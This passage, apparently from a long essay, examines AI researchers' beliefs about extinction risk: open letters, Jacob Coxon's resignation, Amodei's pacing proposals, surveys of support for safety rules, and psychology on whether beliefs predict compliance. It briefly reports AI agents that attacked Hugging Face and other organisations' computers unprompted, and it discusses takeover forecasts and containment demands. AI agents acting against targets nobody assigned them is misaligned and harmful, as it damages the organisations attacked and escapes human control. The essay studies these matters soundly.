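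Zvi also collects the signatories' own comments, which show that people signed the text without agreeing on whether AI development should slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and says that surviving it requires a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Vie McCoy opposes stopping and looks forward to people living alongside many artificial superintelligences. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

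Many employees also had little to lose by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI researcher who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her employer. The letter was about what governments should do, so it committed neither her nor the company to anything. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories at launch (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, apparently because they saw some disadvantage in giving their names.

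ESPAI probably misses many researchers at frontier developers, but the named signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They all signed a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond human understanding or control. The letter shows that some of the people who direct frontier research are concerned about losing control, although it doesn't show how many of their staff agree.

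### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Speaking out against an employer carries more risk. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies responsible, and they wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. The Hill reported that six of the thirteen withheld their names. The number of signatures is an especially poor guide to how many people agree when the penalty for signing is high.

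On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his complaint that the industry hadn't taken in the "civilizational stakes". He also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

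Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about this belief. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The L.A. Times summarized this as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. Hubinger disagreed with Coxon about their employer, however. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, although it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

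Others supported them. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers shared it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less definite, saying he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid every bad outcome at the current pace.

These posts also give some evidence of what the writers' colleagues think, because insiders hear what colleagues say in private. But people talk most to colleagues who share their interests, and Hubinger and Turner both worked on safety, so they probably heard mostly from others interested in it. Coxon's account is useful because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so his colleagues were probably less selected for worry. The warnings are also less independent than they look, because Coxon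 and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, and most of the September posts were replies to Coxon or to each other.

Giving up a good job is strong evidence of sincerity. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that in November Coxon went further and pledged to donate his equity in the company. Someone who only wanted attention could have got it without giving up so much. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his own equity for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so his statement required much less sacrifice than Coxon's pledge.

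A resignation is almost no evidence of how common a belief is. At a company with 4,000 employees, two people would leave if 5% feared extinction and one in a hundred of those would resign over it. Two would also leave if half feared extinction but only one in a thousand of those would resign. Coxon has shown that he believes the danger is real, but an outsider still has to judge the arguments for it.

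### Amodei's essay and the warnings that followed

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. He wrote that two things had convinced him that the industry must improve its models more slowly. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him that a group of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be catastrophic by some of the definitions in the surveys, though not existential.

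He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees to check whether it was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

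Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. It had some reason to think so, because Amodei supports restricting the sale of advanced chips to China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

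In October, more than 400 researchers in AI and cybersecurity from about thirty countries published a letter with more specific demands. elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA* reports that the signatories accused AI companies of irresponsible negligence in their security practices. The letter called for companies to disconnect models capable of cyberattacks from the internet and keep them in high-security containment. It also called for an international body to set safety protocols, and a requirement to report containment failures and then make them public. These demands don't depend on a belief that AI could cause extinction, so a security expert who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could sign because agents have already broken into other organisations' computers.

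Hinton gave his own warning on 11 November, after attending lectures by Paul Christiano in Toronto. He found it terrifying that Christiano thought an AI takeover could happen within 18 months, and planned to say so to a group of government leaders that Friday. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) adds that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. His higher "coin flip" estimate applies only if developers don't slow down. Hinton was passing on Christiano's judgement about timing, so the two men's forecasts of timing are not independent.

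Politicians have begun to treat the number of warnings as an argument for regulation. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a US congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to speak out before Congress regulated the industry. Her question is a fair response to anyone who claims that insiders see no danger, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that the same few hundred people keep repeating themselves.

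On 30 November, Amodei followed his essay with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

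Lifland (2026), who wants a pause, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He welcomes the waiting period but estimates that even the longer version would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. His figures come from his group's own model and are very uncertain. Both men say AI must slow down, but they disagree about whether that means months or years.

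### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics have argued since 2023 that AI companies profit from talk of extinction, because a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, and that attracts investors. Quartz made a version of this argument about Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, which it called partly "a positioning statement". His September essay drew the same suspicion because it came ten weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Alberto reports that some readers dismissed the September essay as a marketing ploy.

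Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". His conduct supports his claim, because he gave up his job at Anthropic and told the public that the company was behaving irresponsibly when it was about to sell shares. Amodei's case is less clear. He says that Anthropic has put caution before speed even when people accused it of hype, but he leads a company that benefits when people think its models are powerful. His motives may be mixed, and we can't separate them by reading his essays.

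Marketing may help to explain which warnings companies choose to publicise, but it can't explain why so many people with nothing to sell believe them. Most of the worried respondents to ESPAI answered in private, and no company's share price depended on their answers. Bengio has been warning about extinction for years as an academic. The Attack Surface, a newsletter whose author interviewed 25 researchers at companies and universities, acknowledges that AI companies "have every incentive to exaggerate", but argues that self-improving AI is no longer safe to dismiss as hype.

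Sincere people can still be wrong. Some critics were unconvinced when Anthropic warned earlier in 2026 that AI might soon start improving itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Optimists in the L.A. Times article point out that predictions of disaster from overpopulation or the Y2K computer bug failed because people noticed the problems and fixed them. That is a reason to expect people to respond to warnings, but it also suggests that the warnings were useful.

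Regulatory capture, the charge LeCun presses hardest, is more difficult to answer because a company can sincerely fear AI and still propose rules that happen to suit it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to the leading companies, but a rival trying to catch up might call it a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

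Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives critics another example. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter defending such models. In its own statement, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown would make it harder for a hostile government to copy a dangerous model, and it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

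Some rules would favour large companies and others would not, so neither a blanket accusation of regulatory capture nor a blanket denial is accurate. Audits and resident evaluators have fixed costs, so they would be hardest on small developers if the law covered those developers. The proposed waiting period would mainly affect whichever company had just built a significantly more capable model, which at the moment is usually one of the leaders.

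Gebru and Human Rights Watch made a separate objection to the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. They thought talk of extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing, and Gebru noted that some of those raising the alarm had "poured billions of dollars into these companies". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks are urgent too. Newspapers and politicians have limited attention, so Gebru could be right that talk of extinction distracts them. Her objection applies less to the containment letter of October 2026, whose signatories wanted action on security failures that had already happened.

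## Which safety rules researchers say they support

The containment letter called for specific rules, and surveys can measure how widely researchers support different kinds of rules. Researchers' answers about safety research, speed, secrecy and responsibility suggest that their estimates of the risk are a poor predictor of which rules they will support.

### More safety research

Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents in ESPAI's 2024 wave wanted AI safety research to have more or much more priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 wave. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 35% of the 2016 respondents wanted more priority and 12% wanted much more, while 41% thought the existing level was about right.

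| Year | Survey | Wanted safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI | 47% |
| 2019 | *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 68% |
| 2023 | ESPAI | 70% |
| 2024 | ESPAI | 72% |

The 2019 survey defined safety research more broadly, as work on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which may have raised its figure. But a change in definition can't explain the whole increase, because Grace and colleagues gave some respondents in 2023 the same definition as in earlier waves. They also found the share had hardly changed since 2022.

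Surprisingly, support for safety research rose by more than twenty points between 2016 and 2022, while the date by which researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved by only two years. Between 2022 and 2024, that date moved 17 years earlier and support barely changed. A sudden belief that advanced AI was close therefore doesn't seem to be what persuaded researchers to want more safety research. However, respondents compare their ideal with the level of research at the time, so if the amount of safety research grew after 2022, a steady 70% would mean that researchers wanted more of it in absolute terms.

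The question is also easy to agree with because it leaves out who would pay for the extra research and what other work would get fewer resources. The older definition covers any research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks, from studies of existential risk to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. A researcher who thinks extinction is science fiction could still agree because they want much more formal verification. Specialists who agree that more research is needed still have to choose among many kinds. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on reliability and security by importance and tractability. Earlier surveys, including one by Schuett and colleagues on governance practices, hadn't produced such a ranking.

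### How fast AI should progress

ESPAI respondents also say which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 wave, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. In 2023, a little over a third wanted faster progress and about as many wanted slower (The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*). That year, 15.6% wanted "much faster" progress and 5% wanted "much slower". The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose to 9% in 2024.

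In the same wave, 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who preferred slower progress was in that worried group, a third of the group would not have wanted to slow down. The real share is probably larger, because some researchers who preferred slower progress probably gave lower risk estimates. Similarly, at least 38% of respondents must have wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. Random subsets of respondents answered these questions, so the figures are approximate, but the gaps are too large to be explained by chance.

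Respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the usual objection to slowing down, that a rival company or country would take the lead, yet most respondents still didn't choose a slower rate. Some presumably think delay itself is harmful, for example because it postpones new medicines. Others may doubt that safety researchers would use the time well.

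However, the question doesn't mention a rule. Someone who would feel most optimistic if AI progressed slowly might still oppose a law to slow it down because she distrusts the government or thinks the law would fail. The 34% is therefore weak evidence of support for a compulsory slowdown, and even weaker for a pause, which is closer to the "much slower" option.

Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll, which ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, thought the development of the most advanced systems should be slowed. Sandle reports that a majority favored slowing or stopping it, a figure that appears to come from the same poll. If so, at least a tenth of the researchers wanted to stop development altogether.

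The poll is too small to establish that opinion has shifted since 2024, though it looks that way and a shift would be unsurprising after the summer's incidents. The 40% has a margin of error of almost ten points, so the true figure could be below ESPAI's 34%. The two surveys also asked different questions and chose their respondents differently. Cybernews has a commercial interest in striking results, and it accepted respondents whose papers were unreviewed preprints.

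The poll is more useful for comparing answers from the same people. Only 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative, so roughly one in ten must have wanted to slow down without expecting a bad outcome. Those views are consistent, because people can want to reduce the risk of a bad outcome even if they don't expect one.

In the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as the main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to think that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These are group averages, so the few who named those worries may not be the ones who wanted speed. Still, someone who takes powerful AI seriously has a reason both to fear it and to want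 its benefits soon.

### Secrecy and review before publication

Academic researchers also decide whether to release their work, including methods, code and trained models. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about these choices in a survey conducted in September and October 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) took part. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics and had somewhat weaker citation records.

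Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", in which researchers seriously discuss the ethical implications of a paper before it appears. 20% of respondents strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. The survey took place in 2019, the year OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, saying that people could use the full model maliciously. It released the full model eight months later.

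Most of the 59% who agreed were lukewarm, and the proposal was fairly mild. The definition called for a strong norm or policy of holding informed discussions. It didn't let reviewers block a paper, so a respondent could agree and still expect to publish everything she wrote. The NeurIPS conference went further in 2020, when it required authors to describe their work's possible impact on society and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after review by ethics advisers. We can't tell from the 2019 answers how many researchers would have supported these measures.

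The survey has evidence that researchers' beliefs matter somewhat to which safety rules they support. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review. Because the same people answered both questions, this link is more reliable than a comparison of totals. But wanting safety to have higher priority is a view about what the field should do, which is different from believing that AI might kill everyone.

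Researchers' support for openness also depended on what was being shared. While 84% thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Researchers typically thought that sharing code, training data and models should be encouraged but not required. Answers did not differ significantly between academia and industry.

Five years later, most respondents to the UCL survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. This could be consistent with the 22%, since a researcher can think that models should generally be open but allow exceptions for dangerous ones. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source", so respondents may have interpreted the term differently. The number of exceptions they would allow matters because once people can download a model, its developer can't recall it or keep it in the sort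 of containment that the October 2026 letter demanded.

### Responsibility and regulation

About two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues because developers of earlier technologies had often found it easy to blame users. The respondents still showed some of this tendency. Nearly a quarter of replies to the open question about worries concerned how people use or misuse AI, while smaller numbers criticised the technology or the people making it.

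Being "held responsible" could mean several things. An engineer might agree because she thinks companies should compensate people their products injure, but strongly object to being sued personally. Somebody else might mean only that developers should feel a moral duty. Lawmakers have to choose between these meanings, and the roughly 66% who agreed may not all support their choice.

In the MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specialists in AI risk also assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to "governance actors", a category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, researchers and the public differ on who should ensure that people use AI safely.

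Two other surveys found broad agreement on general aims. In one, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 475 respondents came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of these, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritised pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. The wording favours the first answer, because hardly anyone would defend an unacceptable balance. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, so many of those who chose the first answer were giving up something they didn't expect soon.

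The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, while 17% of American adults did. Both groups still wanted more regulation, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, so people can be optimistic about AI and want stricter rules. But "more regulation" may refer to privacy, jobs or deepfakes, so this finding is weak evidence about support for rules meant to prevent extinction.

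Researchers' answers also depend on who would be in charge. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked them how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while the American public gave the UN only 1.06. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public.

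OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, and Facebook was the least trusted American one. These scores are too old to describe current opinion, since they predate chatbots like ChatGPT and come from a time when OpenAI had only just begun to move away from being a non-profit. Still, they show why a single question about "regulation" can mislead. A researcher might welcome safety inspections by an international scientific body but resist the same inspections by a defence ministry.

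### Whether support falls when a rule has a cost

These results suggest that researchers agree on general aims but disagree when a rule would cause delay, secrecy or outside interference. ESPAI is the cleanest test of this because the same population answered both kinds of question. In 2024, 72% wanted more safety research, which seems to require no sacrifice, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Respondents chose between more, less or about the same on both questions, so the format doesn't explain the gap.

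| Proposal | Cost the question makes plain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risks and benefits before general AI (AAAI) | Less direct pursuit of general AI | 77% |
| More safety research (ESPAI, 2024) | None | 72% |
| Creators responsible for AI's effects (UCL, 2024) | Blame, of an unspecified kind | About two-thirds |
| Some limit on training data (UCL, 2024) | Less data, or the effort of getting permission | Over 65% |
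| Review before publication (2019) | Time spent on discussion | 59% |
| Slowing the most advanced AI (Cybernews, 2026) | Delay | Almost 40% |
| Slower global progress (ESPAI, 2024) | Delay | 34% |

The answers about training data don't fit the pattern. Only a quarter of UCL respondents thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies either to let creators opt out or to get their explicit permission. 47% of the academics and 43% of the industry researchers chose explicit permission, even though it would be very expensive for a company that trains on billions of documents.

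One explanation is that support depends on whom a rule would burden. A permission rule would burden the largest developers most, while most of the UCL respondents were academics. Most respondents also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, so some may have liked the idea of constraining it. The small difference between academics and industry researchers is only weak evidence against this explanation, because many people in industry use AI without training large models.

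The 2019 questions about military work better show what researchers would personally sacrifice. 58% of the researchers strongly opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Zhang and colleagues asked everyone who objected, strongly or somewhat, what they would do if their own organisation took on such work. Three-quarters said they would avoid working on it themselves, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Support for the norm fell as the sacrifice grew, even though the sacrifices were hypothetical. Still, 31% of all respondents said they would put their jobs at risk, so support can survive a personal sacrifice when people feel strongly enough.

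The 34% who wanted faster progress thought a slower rate would make the future worse, so the division over speed also can't be explained entirely by what researchers would have to give up. A rule that makes developers wait will divide researchers for as long as they disagree about whether waiting helps, but researchers can support a test or a limit on data for many different reasons.

An outside veto would be the hardest test, and lawmakers have moved closer to one in stages. By June 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act dealt with transparency, and Illinois had passed SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company is following its own safety framework. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill under which licensed auditors would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The draft didn't require companies to act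 on the auditors' advice, but a congressional aide said the version to be introduced would. That requirement would come close to giving outsiders a veto. In November 2026, AI companies still decided whether to give outside evaluators access (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)).

A researcher could support any of these stages and reject the next. The survey results above don't separate them, so a politician who cites researchers' wish for "more regulation" can't know whether they support a binding audit. A survey that randomly assigns question wordings, as ESPAI does, could show where support drops if one group were asked about a duty to publish a safety plan, another about an audit of the plan, and a third about an auditor's power to stop a release.

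## Whether a researcher's beliefs predict following safety rules

Researchers can support a safety rule in a survey and ignore it at work. To find out how often this happens, an investigator would have to measure their beliefs before their conduct, because people sometimes adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. The investigator would also need someone other than the researchers to observe that conduct, because people tend to exaggerate how well they behave. Both measurements would have to cover the same people. If 70% of a field supports a rule and 50% follows it, we can't tell from those totals whether the supporters are the ones following it.

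No published study of machine learning researchers appears to meet these conditions. Field compared researchers' beliefs about risk with how well they knew safety concepts, not with their conduct. The survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recorded how many researchers said they would resign over weapons work, but nobody seems to have checked what they did later. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from psychology, from studies of software developers and ethics professors, and from the forms researchers fill in when they submit papers.

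### From belief to intention to conduct

The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s, is a standard account of how beliefs lead to action. In this theory, people mostly do what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on how good or bad they think the action would be (attitude), what they think the people around them expect (perceived social pressure), and how able they think they are to do it (perceived control).

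Ana, the hypothetical tester whose managers brought a launch forward by two weeks, has a favourable attitude towards running the biological-weapons tests on the final model. But her managers want to launch on time, and she doubts that she could finish the tests. The theory predicts that her intention to run them will be weak, and she skips them. Her 10% estimate of extinction risk has little influence because it is a belief about AI in general, not about those tests.

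*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a review of 422 studies in which the average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, social norms or perceptions of risk do.

An extinction estimate is a perception of risk, so it should predict conduct less well than an intention would. Suppose researchers' extinction estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with their intention to follow a safety rule. If the estimates affect conduct only by changing intentions, their correlation with conduct is 0.3 times the correlation between intentions and conduct, or about 0.16.

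Even a correlation of 0.53 doesn't show how much strengthening people's intentions would change their behaviour, because conscientious people may both form good intentions and behave well without the first causing the second. To avoid this problem, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment designed to strengthen their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the untreated group but behaved better than only about 64% of them, where 50% would mean the treatment had no effect.

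Most of this gap comes from people who intend to act and then don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Sheeran and Webb describe several causes, some of which are common in the run-up to a product launch. People are less likely to follow through when the task is difficult, needs other people's cooperation, or conflicts with other goals. In one experiment, prompting people with the goal of moving fast made them worse at carrying out their intention to drive safely.

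People are more likely to act on an intention when it stays stable over time and when it rests on their own view of the consequences instead of pressure from others. They are less likely to act on it when it is part of how they want to be seen and other people notice it, apparently because they already feel they are that kind of person. Signing an open letter might have this effect on some researchers, but nobody has tested it.

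Much of this research is about health and other personal habits. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, covers 193 experiments on health alone. People can exercise without a manager's permission, but a researcher who intends to test a model needs computing power, colleagues and time before the launch. The link between intention and conduct is therefore probably weaker for safety rules inside companies. But a company could strengthen it, for instance by scheduling the tests so that nobody has to remember or argue for them.

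### Why converting everyone may change little

A safety norm can have wide support but much weaker adherence. Suppose, for illustration, that 77% of researchers endorse a norm, matching the share in Field's survey who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Suppose also that 60% of endorsers follow it, compared with 40% of the rest. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 770 would endorse the norm but only 554 would follow it (462 endorsers and 92 others).

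| | Follow the norm | Don't follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse it | 462 | 308 | 770 |
| Don't endorse it | 92 | 138 | 230 |
| Total | 554 | 446 | 1,000 |

About 55% of people follow the norm, well below the share who endorse it. The correlation between endorsing the norm and following it is about 0.17, so endorsement accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in whether people follow it. Of the 446 people who break the norm, 308 (69%) endorse it.

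If a lecture persuaded the other 230 to endorse the norm, and they then followed it as often as the original supporters, adherence would rise from 55% to 60%. But if the original supporters followed the norm more often only because they were more conscientious, the lecture might not raise adherence at all.

Even if supporting a norm were more strongly correlated with following it, persuading more people would have a limited effect, because most already support the norm. If adherence stayed at 55% but the correlation were 0.53, about 70% of supporters and 7% of the others would follow the norm. Converting everyone would then raise adherence to only 70%. In the original example, raising supporters' adherence from 60% to 80% without changing anybody's mind would bring overall adherence to 71%. When a norm is already popular, finding out why its supporters break it is more useful than recruiting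 more of them.

### Ethics codes and ethics professors

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random 78 read a summary of the code and could open the full text. The other 90 learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of which came from real dilemmas developers had posted online.

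The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written such software, 21 in each group. Yet 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

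With only about 50 professionals in each group, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so the code may have had a modest effect that the experiment didn't detect. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding the code to that message. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not decisions. An AI safety rule such as "test the final version before release" can also be far more specific than the ACM code's "avoid harm".

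News stories may influence people more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. If knowing the story caused the difference, AI researchers who know about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may take containment rules more seriously. But nobody randomly assigned students to know about the scandal, and those who knew about it may already have been more interested in ethics.

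Ethics professors spend far longer thinking about right and wrong than anyone in that experiment did. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers, on matters such as voting, answering students' emails, leaving rubbish in conference rooms and paying conference fees. With each comparison weighted equally, ethicists broke the presumed norm 30.1% of the time and the other philosophers 31.0%. Ethics books were also more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries.

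That comparison tests whether ethical expertise improves behaviour, but a 2009 survey came closer to testing whether people follow their own beliefs. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), 573 professors rated various actions as morally good or bad and then reported their own behaviour. For some actions, the investigators also had independent records. Of the ethicists who thought it morally good to pay dues to their academic society, 75% were on the American Philosophical Association's membership list, compared with 52% of the other ethicists (a correlation of 0.24).

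| Correlation between moral opinion and behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (state records) | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Keeping in touch with one's mother (own report) | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Giving to charity (own report) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| All measures combined | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The combined figures are close to the 0.17 in the invented example. They vary a lot between kinds of behaviour, so we would learn little about one safety rule from a study of another. Ethicists show no sign of following their own opinions more consistently than other professors do.

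The professors' self-reports were often unreliable. Of the ethicists not on the membership list, 44% said they were members. *Ethicists' and Nonethicists' Responsiveness to Student E-mails* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) found that 83% of ethicists thought it morally bad not to answer students' emails consistently. Most professors claimed to answer at least 95% of them. When the investigators sent emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, ethicists answered 62% and the other two groups answered 58–59%. Spam filters may explain some of the missing replies, but a survey alone would have greatly overstated how often the professors replied.

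People who answer surveys may also behave better than people who don't. The membership list included 68% of the philosophers who took part and 52% of those who ignored the invitation. A survey that asked AI researchers whether they follow safety rules could therefore overstate adherence, both because some respondents would exaggerate and because some of the least compliant researchers wouldn't reply.

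Schwitzgebel and Rust compared the same people's opinions and conduct, which nobody seems to have done for AI researchers. But some of their records of conduct predate the survey, so they didn't always measure opinions first. The conduct was also mostly private and required little effort. Answering an email doesn't reduce an employer's income, so the link between opinions and conduct could be weaker in a company where following a safety rule delays a product. It could also be stronger, since a researcher who fears human extinction has a better reason to act on her belief than someone who mildly approves of paying dues.

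### Impact statements and checklists

Conference paperwork shows how AI researchers respond to a norm about harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses all 1,898 of the final social impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. The requirement made researchers write something, though many put little effort into it. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that official guidance was limited and describes a small survey of 50 researchers. They regarded the statement with "nonchalance" and as a "burden", even though most had spent less than two hours on it. That may be plenty for a paper on abstract theory, but it is very little time to think through how people might misuse a new system.

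More recent evidence comes from EMNLP, a leading language processing conference that requires authors to complete a 23-question checklist on matters such as risks, data, experiments and the treatment of human participants. The conference published the checklists for its accepted papers in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 of them. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impact of their work. Authors who answer "no" to a question must often explain why. In the conference's main track, about 45% of these explanations were blank or at most ten words long. The question about risks had the highest share of blanks, at 17%. In 6% of all checklists, some answers contradicted each other.

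Jinnath and Zhao see this as evidence of surface compliance, but some of their measures are harsh. One question on the form is whether a paper discusses potential risks, and an author who studies Latin verb endings may reasonably answer "no". The two researchers count "Not applicable to our work" as a poor explanation because it is short, though it may be true. Blank boxes and contradictions are harder to excuse, especially since authors apparently knew the conference would publish their answers.

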